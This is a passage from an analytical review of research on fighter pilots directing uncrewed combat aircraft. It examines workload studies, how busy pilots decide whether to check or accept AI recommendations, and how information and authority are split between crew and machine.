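Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, built a more detailed estimate with IMPRINT, software that simulates a person's tasks and adds up their demands. They based it on an earlier simulator experiment in which nine experienced former military pilots each flew four air-to-air engagements. In each, the pilot flew a fighter and commanded three uncrewed aircraft against four enemies, with ten minutes to destroy them before a friendly bomber arrived and became vulnerable. The pilots' commands ranged from "turn left" to "attack target".

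Andrews and colleagues used video of these engagements to work out how long each task took and how likely each decision was. They then scored every task for its visual, auditory, cognitive and physical demands. The simulated pilot flew, directed the uncrewed aircraft, fought and listened to the radio at the same time, and the software calculated the total demand at each moment. The researchers treated totals above 60 as overload. They also created a second version of the model, in which the pilot fought the four enemies alone, to estimate how much the uncrewed aircraft added to the demand.

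| Model output | With three uncrewed aircraft | Fighter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 42.34 | 33.83 |
| Highest workload during the attack, in one example run | 61 | 47 |
| Average number of enemies surviving, of four | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Runs in which all four enemies were destroyed | 18.4% | 0% |

Average workload was about 25 per cent higher with the uncrewed aircraft, but the units come from a scoring scale, so a real pilot wouldn't necessarily feel 25 per cent busier. The peaks are probably more informative. In the example run, workload crossed the threshold of 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived while the pilot was already busy. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the load was manageable as long as there was no emergency or prolonged radio traffic, and that pilots might delay or shorten their communications during an engagement. But they acknowledged that heavy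 radio traffic is likely in real air combat.

The model's inputs also suggest that supervising an aircraft is harder than giving it orders. A high-level order such as "attack target" has a demand score of 6.6, and a low-level order has a score of 7.3. Watching the aircraft carry out the order scores 10.8 for a high-level order and 11.8 for a low-level one, and deciding whether to override the aircraft scores 11.2. On these figures, simplifying an order makes it only slightly easier to give. Giving fewer orders and watching less would reduce the pilot's workload more, but whether a pilot can safely watch less depends on how reliable the aircraft is.

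Analysts assigned these demand scores using their own judgement. Only the task times and decision probabilities came from observing pilots, and all nine pilots had uncrewed aircraft. The workload of 33.83 for the fighter alone is therefore a prediction about a situation that was not observed. The lone fighter is also a weak comparison, because it destroyed an average of about one enemy in every five engagements. An air force without uncrewed aircraft would presumably send several crewed fighters, whose pilots would also have to talk to each other.

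*Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), the master's thesis behind this work, concluded that a pilot could command up to three uncrewed aircraft against four enemies with acceptable workload. It includes charts comparing the model with the simulator experiment on how many aircraft survived and how long events took, but a model could match those results and still produce the wrong workload scores. The original experiment used three uncrewed aircraft, so the thesis does not establish that pilots would fail with more.

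### Eight German pilots in a simulator

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich measured workload in eight active German Air Force pilots, a group closer to the eventual users. The pilots differed in age, experience and aircraft type. After two days of training, each flew six missions from take-off to landing in a generic fighter cockpit under a projection dome, with a stick, a throttle and three touchscreens. The pilots gave the uncrewed aircraft tasks, and the software worked out routes and how to use sensors and weapons. An assistant system helped with planning and used eye tracking to estimate what the pilot was doing.

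The researchers designed three missions of increasing difficulty, and each pilot flew every mission with two different uncrewed teams. After each mission, the pilots rated their workload on a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Mission | Uncrewed team | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Find mobile targets; all defences known | Combat aircraft | 34.3% |
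| Find mobile targets; all defences known | One combat aircraft and a swarm of about ten small drones | 29.5% |
| Find an urgent target; defences partly known | Combat aircraft | 36.5% |
| Find an urgent target; defences partly known | The same combat aircraft and a swarm of about ten | 36.5% |
| Suppress air defences for other aircraft | Combat aircraft allowed to choose targets within a set area | 41.8% |
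| Suppress air defences for other aircraft | The same combat aircraft and about ten decoys | 49.0% |

In the second mission, adding about ten drones left the average workload unchanged. The pilot dealt with the swarm as a single team member, and the drones organised themselves. They searched the target area in 45 seconds, compared with 225 seconds for a combat aircraft. This is good evidence that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to workload when one order can direct many of them, but it is little help in predicting the workload of directing ten independent jets that might each need a separate decision.

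Workload rose more clearly with mission difficulty. It also differed by about 7 percentage points between the two versions of the hardest mission, and the researchers attributed this to the combat aircraft's greater autonomy in the first version. They may be right, but the second version also added decoys, so the experiment can't separate the effect of autonomy from that of the decoys. With only eight pilots, a few unusual ratings could shift an average by several points.

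Greater autonomy seems to have made the pilots less aware of threats. After the mission in which the combat aircraft chose their own targets, 75 per cent of the pilots could no longer name the number and type of the missile systems they had encountered. Those pilots would be badly placed to take over if the software failed. The researchers concluded that the level of automation has to suit the situation, which leaves open when it should adapt to the pilot's workload.

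No pilot reported feeling overwhelmed at any point. But the experiment had no missions without uncrewed aircraft, so the ratings can't show how much work those aircraft added. The published description says only that there were fewer than ten combat aircraft, and a workload of 36.5 per cent would mean something very different with two than with eight.

The assistant system's estimates of what pilots were doing are harder to reconcile with the fan-out formula. Flying and navigating took up about 46 per cent of mission time, checking the tactical situation 53 per cent, monitoring 32 per cent and mission planning 27 per cent. These total 158 per cent, so the activities must have overlapped. A pilot might check the position of an uncrewed jet and an enemy radar in the same glance at the map. Subtracting the time spent flying and fighting from 100 per cent would therefore understate the time available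 for the uncrewed aircraft.

Averaging workload over a whole mission can also hide the minutes when a pilot has no spare capacity, because it combines a quiet flight home with the worst minute of an attack. Thompson's Iowa thesis addressed this problem by studying pilots whose own aircraft were flown by an AI and looking for the phases of air combat manoeuvring that left them enough capacity for other tasks. Handing over the flying may not free the pilot in every phase, because a close pass with another aircraft may demand attention no matter who is flying. If so, a pilot could direct uncrewed aircraft comfortably between engagements but hardly at all during them, and designers would need to know the pilot's spare capacity in each phase.

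### The tablet in the cockpit

Press accounts disagree about how the F-22 pilot gave orders to the MQ-20 in February 2026. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reported that the test replaced the tablet from the October 2025 flight with software running on the fighter, paired with a "pilot vehicle interface" called Bashi. GA-ASI's announcement of the February flight also mentioned Bashi.

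According to Autonodyne (2026), which makes Bashi, the pilot directed the MQ-20 on 13 February "using the Bashi tablet". A pilot vehicle interface is how a pilot gives orders and sees the results, and it can run on a tablet. GA-ASI (2025) called the interface on the October flight a "Pilot Vehicle Interface (PVI) tablet". Both flights therefore used a tablet, and the February test is not evidence that the Air Force has stopped using them. Autonodyne also demonstrated its tablet software with an F-16 in Tucson, Arizona, in late 2025.

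Tablets are convenient for testing because engineers can change the software without redesigning the cockpit. In a fight, though, the pilot has to look down, find the right symbol and touch it accurately. In a turn at six times the force of gravity, the pilot's arm is effectively six times as heavy. Pilots can work physical switches by feel, and the stick of an F-16 offers the thumb about sixteen choices, according to a book quoted in Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*. A General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, as SlashGear noted.

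Lockheed Martin (2025) described the October 2025 flight as a breakthrough in which single-seat aircraft control drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". The flight showed that a pilot could send orders from the cockpit. Determining whether the interface was simple enough for combat would require measuring how long each order took, how often pilots made mistakes and what they missed outside while looking down. The Munich pilots used touchscreens successfully, but they did so in a simulator with a projection dome, which does not reproduce the sustained forces of a hard turn.

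### Claims about aircraft per pilot

In the October 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that fighters had flown alongside both types of CCA during the summer without controlling them. Photographs of a fighter in formation with an uncrewed jet therefore do not show how many aircraft a pilot can direct.

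The proposed numbers are much higher. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, mentions ratios from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter and says the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. The next table, calculated by rearranging the fan-out formula, shows how long each uncrewed jet would have to work unattended at these ratios. It assumes separate 10-second interactions and different amounts of spare time for the pilot.

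| Aircraft per pilot | All of the pilot's time available | 40% available | 10% available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 15 s | 90 s |
| 3 | 20 s | 65 s | 290 s |
| 6 | 50 s | 140 s | 590 s |
| 8 | 70 s | 190 s | 790 s |

A pilot with 40 per cent of their time to spare could plausibly direct three aircraft if each can operate without input for about a minute. With eight aircraft, each would have to do so for more than three minutes. If a close fight left the pilot only 10 per cent, each of the eight would have to operate without input for about 13 minutes at a time, longer than the entire engagement that the nine former military pilots flew. Whether one pilot can direct eight aircraft therefore depends mostly on how long the aircraft can operate without input, or on how many of them can share an order.

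Collins Aerospace, which makes cockpit electronics, ran a demonstration with six simulated CCA at a trade show in September 2022. Roza, a journalist, sat in the mock cockpit for an attack mission. One CCA lost its jamming sensor, another could no longer release its bombs, two were shot down, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on Roza's own aircraft. When the sensor failed, Britt Hurst, a former F-15C pilot who works for the company, ordered that aircraft to loiter and gave its task to another. The software also estimated the chance of success and recommended solutions. The demonstration showed the kinds of decisions a pilot may face when several aircraft fail together. It did not measure whether a pilot could make those decisions while flying, and Roza had an expert there to help.

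Better cockpits have reduced crew workload before. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, told Roza that the F-4 Phantom of the 1960s needed a second crew member to manage its sensors and weapons. The later, more advanced F-15 mostly needed only a pilot, because its designers had found ways to provide more information without adding too much work. Something similar could happen with CCA, but the F-15's designers dealt with one aircraft, whereas uncrewed jets can run into different problems in different places at the same time.

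In December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", Trevithick reported. Cropsey compared what pilots need to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works better for giving orders to uncrewed aircraft than for supervising them. A phone's owner usually finds out quickly when it has stopped working, but a pilot may have to look for the fault in an uncrewed jet 50 kilometres away. Andrews and colleagues scored looking as more demanding than giving the order.

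## How does workload change the decision to rely on the AI?

In a fight, a pilot may accept a recommendation that they would have checked on a quiet patrol, even if they don't trust the AI any more than before. Checking takes time and attention, which are scarce in a fight. A pilot who relies on the AI more can therefore seem to trust it more when they are only busier. For the same reason, a pilot whose trust is well calibrated can still over-rely on the AI when overloaded.

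### The cost of checking

Suppose a pilot receives a track and can either accept it at once or check it first. Let p be the chance, in the pilot's estimate, that the track is right, L the loss from accepting a wrong track, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. Accepting without checking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c

If p, the pilot's trust in the AI, is 0.9 and L is 100, the expected loss from accepting a track unchecked is 10. On a quiet patrol, the loss from sending the uncrewed jet back for another look might be 4, so the pilot checks. With a missile in the air, the loss from the same check might be 15 because it takes attention away from surviving, so the pilot accepts the track unchecked, even though p is still 0.9.

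Under the rule, checking is worthwhile when p is below 1 − c/L, which is 0.96 on the quiet patrol and 0.85 under attack. Workload therefore changes the decision only for a pilot who thinks the track is between 85 and 96 per cent likely to be right. A pilot who thinks it 99 per cent likely accepts the track in both situations, and one who thinks it 70 per cent likely checks it in both.

Real checks are less effective than the rule assumes. The rule assumes that a check finds every error, that the pilot can then avoid the whole loss, and that checking never leads the pilot to reject a correct track. If a check catches only a fraction d of errors, it is worthwhile when d(1 − p)L exceeds c. With d at 0.5, a check in the example saves 5 on average, slightly more than the quiet patrol's c of 4. If the check also makes the pilot reject 5 per cent of correct tracks, at a loss of 50 each, those rejections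 reduce the average saving by 0.05 × 0.9 × 50 = 2.25, to 2.75. The pilot then does better to accept the track unchecked, even on the quiet patrol. Higher workload probably lowers d as well as raising c, since a one-second glance catches fewer errors than ten seconds of study.

The rule also depends on the pilot's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose jamming has reduced the real chance that the track is right to 0.6, but the pilot still believes it is 0.9. The real expected loss is 40, so the pilot should check even when the loss from checking is 15. By not checking, the pilot also misses the chance to discover that the estimate is out of date.

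### When a busy pilot drops the AI

Workload can also make a pilot rely on the AI less. A pilot can often do the task by hand. The expected loss is (1 − p)L for accepting the AI's output unchecked, c for checking it, and m for doing the task by hand, where m includes the effort and the pilot's own mistakes. Suppose c is 15 and m is 12. If (1 − p)L is 10, accepting the output unchecked is the best choice. But if a mistake would be three times as serious, (1 − p)L rises to 30 and doing the task by hand becomes the best choice, even though p is still 0.9.

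Alex Kirlik made a similar argument in 1993, using a model of a laboratory task to show that people can sensibly leave an aid unused when engaging and managing it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, because it lowers the pilot's estimate of m. In experiments on simulated process control, John Lee and Neville Moray found that people's choice between manual and automatic control depended on their confidence in their own ability as well as their trust in the automation.

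A busy pilot is more likely to accept the AI's output unchecked when accepting it takes one tap, the task takes a long time by hand, and a mistake would do limited harm. Doing the task without the AI makes more sense when the AI needs repeated orders and constant watching, a mistake could be fatal, and the pilot can do the task almost automatically. An experienced pilot who is overloaded will probably take the controls if an AI is flying their own jet close to the ground. If an uncrewed jet is running a search 50 kilometres away, the pilot cannot take over in the same way and can realistically only accept, check or ignore its track.

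These are predictions from the rule, and the effort involved depends heavily on the cockpit's design. If watching an uncrewed aircraft takes more effort than giving it orders, as in the model by Andrews and colleagues, a pilot short of time would save the most effort by watching less. The pilot might leave the aircraft unwatched, which is over-reliance if it then goes wrong, or send it away from the fight, which gives up its missiles and sensors.

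### Complacency

Researchers call operators complacent when they monitor automation less than they should and miss its failures as a result. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They found it in experts as well as novices. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people without pilot training watched an automated engine monitor while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. They missed many more of the monitor's failures than people who had no other tasks.

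The checking rule predicts this, because each look at the monitor takes attention from the other tasks. But a sensible pilot will also miss some failures. If a pilot glances at a reliable jet once a minute and its sensor fails for 20 seconds, the pilot will miss the failure two times out of three. For this reason, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone do not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked, given the other tasks and the automation's record, and show that the person looked less often.

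Parasuraman and Manzey also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, when people do nothing because the automation reported no problem, and commission errors, when people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention.

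Some commission errors are hard to explain by the effort of checking. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, describes a 1997 experiment by Conejo and Wickens with an Army target-recognition aid. When the aid pointed to the wrong object, pilots were still very likely to choose that object, even though they knew what the true target was and could see it on the display, so checking would have taken almost no effort. They may have stopped looking once they had an answer, in which case making checks quicker would not have helped much.

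People can also forget that they are able to check. Daly reports that participants in a 2001 command-and-control experiment by Fields could contact a source to verify suspect information. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so, and others that they had forgotten they could. The first group fits the checking rule, but the participants who forgot were not deciding whether checking was worth the effort, so a reminder might have helped them more than extra time.

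### Task load and doubtful data

In a master's thesis, US Air Force captain Daly tested what busy people do when they have reason to doubt their data. The forty participants were graduate students at the Air Force Institute of Technology and officer cadets. They used a simulator for weapons directors, who direct fighters from aboard an AWACS radar plane. None had experience of that job. After two training sessions, each participant defended an area around Malta against simulated aircraft, with software recommending how to use the friendly aircraft. Participants could accept one recommendation with a single click or all current recommendations from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

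Daly divided the participants into four groups of ten. Two groups read in their briefing that an information-warfare attack appeared to have targeted the software behind the recommendations, and that the recommendations had become about 15 per cent less effective and reliable in tests. The other two read nothing about an attack. In each pair, one group had about 2.5 times as many aircraft to handle as the other. Afterwards, participants rated their trust on a six-point scale.

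| Briefing | Task load | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack on the software | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack on the software | High | 3.38 | 62% |

Among participants who had read about the attack, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of the AI's recommendations. That group's average trust was slightly lower, so greater trust cannot explain the difference. Accepting a recommendation was much faster than directing aircraft by hand, and speed mattered more to participants with more aircraft to direct.

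With only ten people in each group, the data are compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 2 to 37 percentage points. Daly concluded that task load changes the relationship between trust and use, which would require load to have a larger effect after the attack briefing than without it. Acceptance rose by 20 points with the briefing and 2 points without it, but Daly compared the groups in pairs and did not test the difference between these two increases. A test calculated from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The groups that had read nothing about an attack also accepted more than 80 per cent of recommendations at low load, which left less room for an increase.

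The briefing described an attack, but none took place. Daly had hoped to alter the recommendations during the task, but the computers were not powerful enough. The experiment could not measure over-reliance because there were no deliberately wrong recommendations for participants to accept. If they took the briefing to mean that the software was right 85 per cent of the time, accepting more recommendations when busy may have been sensible.

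In 2004, Daly published an article on task load, trust and deception with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch, which appears to have used the same forty participants as his thesis. If so, the article is evidence about how people behave when they expect deception. It does not show how well busy people detect deceptive data, because these participants were given none.

In Ranes and colleagues' study, Army aviators also followed more prompts when they were busier, so Daly's result is somewhat less likely to apply only to students and cadets.

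### Raising the stakes

Combat makes it harder to check the AI, but it also makes mistakes more serious. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reported an experiment for the US Air Force that raised the stakes without adding tasks. Thirty people each received $50 and played a seven-minute air-defence simulation. Each controlled four uncrewed aircraft that guarded one zone, while an autonomous teammate guarded another zone with four more. Those who scored below a set number of points lost $10 in the low-stakes group and $40 in the high-stakes group. Participants could also destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, which Shaw treated as a sign of low trust.

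The scoring system determined when intervening was worthwhile. Destroying one of the most dangerous enemies in the teammate's zone earned 50 points if the teammate did it, but only 30 if the participant did. If an enemy reached the no-fly zone, 30 points were deducted. Let q be the chance that the teammate would destroy the enemy, and suppose that the participant would always succeed. Leaving the enemy to the teammate earned an average of 50q − 30(1 − q), or 80q − 30 points, and intervening earned 30. Intervening was therefore worthwhile only if q was below 0.75. The threshold was the same for the less dangerous enemies, which had smaller rewards and penalties.

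The money did not change this threshold, so two participants who had the same estimate of q and wanted as many points as possible should have made the same choices whether they were playing for $10 or $40. But the high-stakes group intervened more often. Fewer enemies reached that group's no-fly zone, but its scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concluded that people in high-risk situations may rely too little on automation and add to their own workload unnecessarily.

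That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the results support. More enemies got through from the teammate's zone than from the participants' zones, so some distrust of the teammate may have been justified. The larger sum may also have made people try harder at everything, including in the teammate's zone. Shaw's report gives no test statistics or workload ratings for the experiment, so the added workload is an inference from the extra interventions.

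In the checking rule, higher stakes increase L, which favours checking, while higher workload increases c, which favours accepting the AI's output. Combat increases both. If L in the earlier example doubles to 200, the expected loss is 20, so a pilot should check if c is 15 but not if it is 25. Knowing that a pilot is under stress is therefore not enough to predict whether reliance will rise or fall.

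### Four uncrewed aircraft and an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people in a setting much closer to a fighter directing CCA. Half were pilots with military backgrounds and an average of about 1,600 flight hours, in aircraft including the F-16, the F-35 and the Apache. The other half had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator, using a cockpit tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences.

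In each mission, participants had to decide whether each of five tracks was a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score by opening the data from each aircraft. The scores identified targets and decoys correctly when the system was accurate, but could mislead when it was inaccurate. After each decision, participants saw a message showing whether they had been right.

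The experimenters varied workload by turning some fishing boats hostile in two of the missions, which meant participants had to steer around those boats' detection areas. In the other two missions, all the boats stayed neutral. Participants rated their trust on the tablet using the five-point CONS scale, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each mission.

Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that Scielzo and Lin classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with bad ones. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the good missions. But participants found out the truth after every decision, which made it unusually easy to learn how good the system was. The trust averages also gave extra weight to ratings made soon after this feedback. A pilot in combat may never learn whether a track was false, so trust would probably follow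 accuracy less closely.

The evidence on workload is much weaker. In one of Scielzo and Lin's four missions, participants who reported higher workload followed fewer recommendations (a correlation of −0.51) and identified fewer tracks correctly (−0.45). They found no significant correlations of this kind in the other three. They tested only for a negative relationship. Their p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 also fit a sample of about 18 people better than one of 28.

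Even if these correlations are real, they don't show that workload made people reject the AI's help. Most of the recommendations in that mission were wrong, so rejecting them should have improved accuracy. But people who reported higher workload complied less and were also less accurate, which suggests they were struggling with the mission as a whole. Participants also rated their workload after finding out how they had done, and one of the six NASA-TLX scales is a rating of their own performance. Poor performance may therefore have raised the workload ratings, and high workload may also have worsened performance.

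Scielzo and Lin concede that the hostile boats may not have been demanding enough. They do not report average NASA-TLX scores for the four missions, so it is unclear whether participants found the missions with hostile boats harder. The paper's summary of the design also disagrees with its results text about which recommendations were right in missions 3 and 4.

| Mission | Hostile boats | Right recommendations, according to the design summary | Right recommendations, according to the results text |
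|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Last 2 of 5 | Last 2 of 5 |
| 2 | Yes | All 5 | All 5 |
| 3 | No | None | First 3 of 5 |
| 4 | No | First 2 of 5 | None |

On either version, 7 of the 10 recommendations were right in the missions with hostile boats, but only 3 or 2 were right in the missions without them. Comparing high and low workload therefore also means comparing a fairly good system with a bad one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of workload from that of the system's accuracy.

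The disagreement also affects the paper's conclusion about trust. Scielzo and Lin found that trust was high in missions 2 and 3 and low in missions 1 and 4. They inferred that the first recommendations in a mission anchor trust, and that later changes in accuracy make no significant difference. This explanation is consistent with the results text, which implies that the two high-trust missions began with right recommendations and the two low-trust missions with wrong ones. The design summary contradicts it, because by that account one high-trust mission had no right recommendations and one low-trust mission began with two right ones.

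The results text and the design summary give different counts of correct recommendations, and the results text is more likely to be right. It reports that 8 of 10 recommendations were correct in the high-trust missions and 2 of 10 in the low-trust ones, which would explain a trust gap of 1.45 points. The design summary's counts of 5 and 4 would make such a large gap very hard to explain. Mission 3 also had more correct recommendations than mission 1, so first impressions are not the only possible explanation. Averaging trust over a whole mission can also hide a change near the end. A better test would compare each person's ratings just before and just after the accuracy changed.

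Scielzo and Lin appear to have treated repeated missions by the same person as if different people had flown them. They report F(3, 84) = 23.99 for the comparison of trust across the four missions. The 84 reflects the amount of independent data and fits 88 separate observations, whereas a standard analysis of 28 people who each completed all four missions would give 81. The comparison of good and bad missions should give 27, but the paper again has 84. The difference in trust is large enough that a correct analysis would probably still find it. Weaker results are more doubtful, such as the correlations of 0.41 and 0.48 that link a trust questionnaire given after each mission to accuracy and compliance. Each person contributed several points to these correlations, so they rest on less independent evidence than the paper implies.

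CONS ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy or compliance, although Scielzo and Lin describe CONS as related to performance in their discussion. They also say they validated CONS for pilots directing CCA, but they report the main results for pilots and non-pilots together. Pilots scored higher than non-pilots on a questionnaire about their propensity to trust technology in general, averaging 3.96 against 3.58. The pilots were also much older, with an average age of 50 compared with 33, so age may explain the difference.

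Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, the simulator maker that funded the study. Scielzo had also helped develop CONS, which the paper recommends for future work. These interests make it more important to resolve the inconsistencies, though they don't make the results wrong. Ideally, independent researchers would reanalyse the data or repeat the experiment with a heavier workload.

### Does workload lower trust, or does distrust raise workload?

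Citing earlier research, Scielzo and Lin argue that distrust can raise workload. If an uncrewed aircraft fails to perform as its pilot expects, they write, the pilot may lose trust, work harder and begin to micromanage the aircraft. Workload might also lower trust, for example if a busy pilot finds the AI's messages irritating. Or poor recommendations could both raise workload and lower trust, by giving the pilot more errors to fix and less reason to trust the AI. Trust and workload would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

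Daly's experiment is the better test of whether workload lowers trust, because he assigned people to high or low load and kept the software the same. Under high load, trust on the six-point scale was 0.18 points higher in the groups with the ordinary briefing and 0.16 points lower in the groups that had read about the attack. The average effect of load, calculated from the published figures, was 0.01 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to +0.5. The attack briefing lowered trust by an average of 1.35 points. So in a single short session, load had little or no effect on trust, while information about the software had a large one. The experiment did not test whether months of overwork would lower a pilot's trust.

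The evidence that distrust raises workload is less direct. Daly did not report whether the attack briefing made the task feel harder, but the simulator's controls suggest that it would have. Suppose participants clicked once to accept a recommendation and three times to direct aircraft by hand when they did not accept one. At low load, 100 recommendations would have taken about 135 clicks with the ordinary briefing and 216 with the attack briefing, an increase of 60 per cent. The real increase may have been smaller, because participants could accept several recommendations at once and may have let some lapse. In Shaw's experiment, people who intervened in the teammate's zone also gave themselves extra work, but they may have intervened because the stakes were higher rather than because they distrusted the teammate.

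If distrust creates work, that work may force people to rely on an AI they distrust. A pilot who has seen several false tracks may start to check every one. Each check leaves less time for the rest of the fight, so the next is harder to fit in, and eventually the pilot has to accept tracks unchecked or stop using the jet. Daly's busiest group looks like an example of accepting under pressure, since it had the lowest trust of the four and still accepted 62 per cent of recommendations. A commander who looked only at how often that group used the software might conclude that the warning had little effect on the group's trust.

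To find out how trust and workload affect each other over time, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks and the AI's accuracy independently, and measure trust, workload and checking several times in each mission. If workload lowers trust, trust should fall after new tasks arrive even though the AI's accuracy has not changed. If distrust raises workload, a run of wrong recommendations should lead to more checking and higher workload even though the pilot's other tasks have not changed. Some missions should also withhold feedback on whether participants were right, since pilots in combat will often not get it.

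## How are information and authority divided between crew and machine?

Before the mission, designers decide who senses and interprets the situation, who chooses what to do, and who may overrule whom. These choices determine how long a pilot needs to check the AI and what the pilot can do after finding an error. If an uncrewed jet supplies all the evidence, its software has a large influence on the pilot's decisions, even if the pilot makes every one. The power to cancel anything the jet does is of little use if the display doesn't show what the jet is about to do.

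*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) describes a scenario in which a swarm of drones guards a small military base. The drones choose their own sensors and flight paths, as well as what information to send the base commander. They make most decisions themselves until they detect something unusual or can't cope. The commander then has to catch up quickly and decide what to do, knowing mainly what the drones chose to send.

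### Four stages of finding a radar

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing automated tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table shows one way to divide the work when a pilot with three uncrewed jets has to find a mobile air-defence radar and identify its type.

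| Stage | What the machine does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The jets listen for radar pulses and measure the direction they come from | Chooses the search area and whether any aircraft may transmit |
| Analysis | Software estimates the radar's position and compares its pulses with a library of known types | Compares the result with intelligence, such as reports of decoys |
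| Decision | Software recommends avoiding the radar, jamming it, taking a closer look or attacking | Chooses one of these |
| Action | A jet flies the route and points its camera or jammer | Authorises any release of a weapon |

A single jet listening to a radar 60 kilometres away can measure its direction but not its distance. At that range, an error of one degree moves the bearing line on the map by about a kilometre. A second jet listening from elsewhere provides another line, and the radar should be near the point where the two cross. The pilot never hears the pulses or measures an angle, and at the decision stage chooses among options that depend on two earlier stages of work by the machine.

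Parasuraman and colleagues also described ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. The two levels may feel similar on a quiet patrol, but they have opposite results when the pilot is too busy to answer. If the machine suggests jamming and the pilot doesn't respond, the jet holds off at level 5 but starts jamming at level 6, which gives away its position.

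In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This harm appeared most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Few participants in such research are military pilots, but the result supports giving machines a large share of gathering and analysing information, and being more careful about letting them choose actions, provided that the crew can tell when the analysis is wrong.

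### A fused answer or the raw data

Designers can fuse the three jets' readings into one answer, such as "missile radar, 80 per cent", or show what each jet measured and let the pilot combine the readings. A fused answer is much faster for the pilot to use, but different evidence can produce the same score.

Suppose the emitter is either a real missile radar or a decoy, and the pilot initially considers them equally likely. For each jet, let r be how many times more likely its reading would be from a real radar than from a decoy. An r of 4 is evidence for a real radar, 0.25 is equally strong evidence for a decoy, and 1 is no evidence either way. If the jets' errors are independent, the software multiplies the three values to get the odds:

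odds = r(A) × r(B) × r(C)

score = odds / (1 + odds)

| Evidence | Jet A | Jet B | Jet C | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three lean weakly towards a real radar | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 80% |
| Only jet A has any evidence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Jet C disagrees with A and B | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 80% |

When jet C disagrees with A and B, a pilot who sees only "80 per cent" has no reason to look into why. If C's receiver is faulty, the pilot should ignore C, and the score from A and B alone is 94 per cent. If a decoy has fooled A and B while C has identified it correctly, the score from C alone is 20 per cent.

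One faulty receiver can also produce a high score. If C's receiver wrongly reports an r of 100 while A and B each report 0.5, the odds are 25 and the score is 96 per cent, even though two of the three jets have evidence for a decoy. The calculation also fails if the jets share an error. If A and B use the same out-of-date library, their two readings of 4 are one piece of evidence, and counting it once would reduce the score in the last row of the table from 80 to 50 per cent.

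With raw data, the pilot can see that jet C differs from the other two, but not whether it is wrong. The other two jets' agreement counts against C only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Reading all three jets' data at 5 seconds each would also take more than half a minute for a pilot who can spare 40 per cent of their attention. People are poor at combining probabilities in their heads, so a pilot with three good sensors would probably do worse with raw data than with a fused score.

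A compromise is to show the fused score, add a warning when the jets disagree, and keep each jet's data one tap away. The tablet in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator let participants open the data behind a confidence score. With a disagreement warning, the pilot would know when opening that data is worth the time. But the warning wouldn't help if all three jets made the same mistake.

### When the link drops

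When the link breaks, neither the pilot nor the jet receives the other's new information. Suppose jet B loses contact for 90 seconds. During that time, B's sensors detect the radar's crew switching it off and driving it away, while the pilot learns that friendly troops are nearby and cancels the attack. Because neither update gets through, the pilot and B may each act sensibly on the information they have and still work against each other.

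After B is lost, a fused display may show the radar symbol in the same place with the same score, because the software is still counting B's last report. If the software instead drops B's evidence, the score can change sharply without any new information about the radar. In the example where C disagreed, losing B would lower the score from 80 to 50 per cent, and losing C would raise it to 94 per cent. The pilot could easily mistake either change for new evidence.

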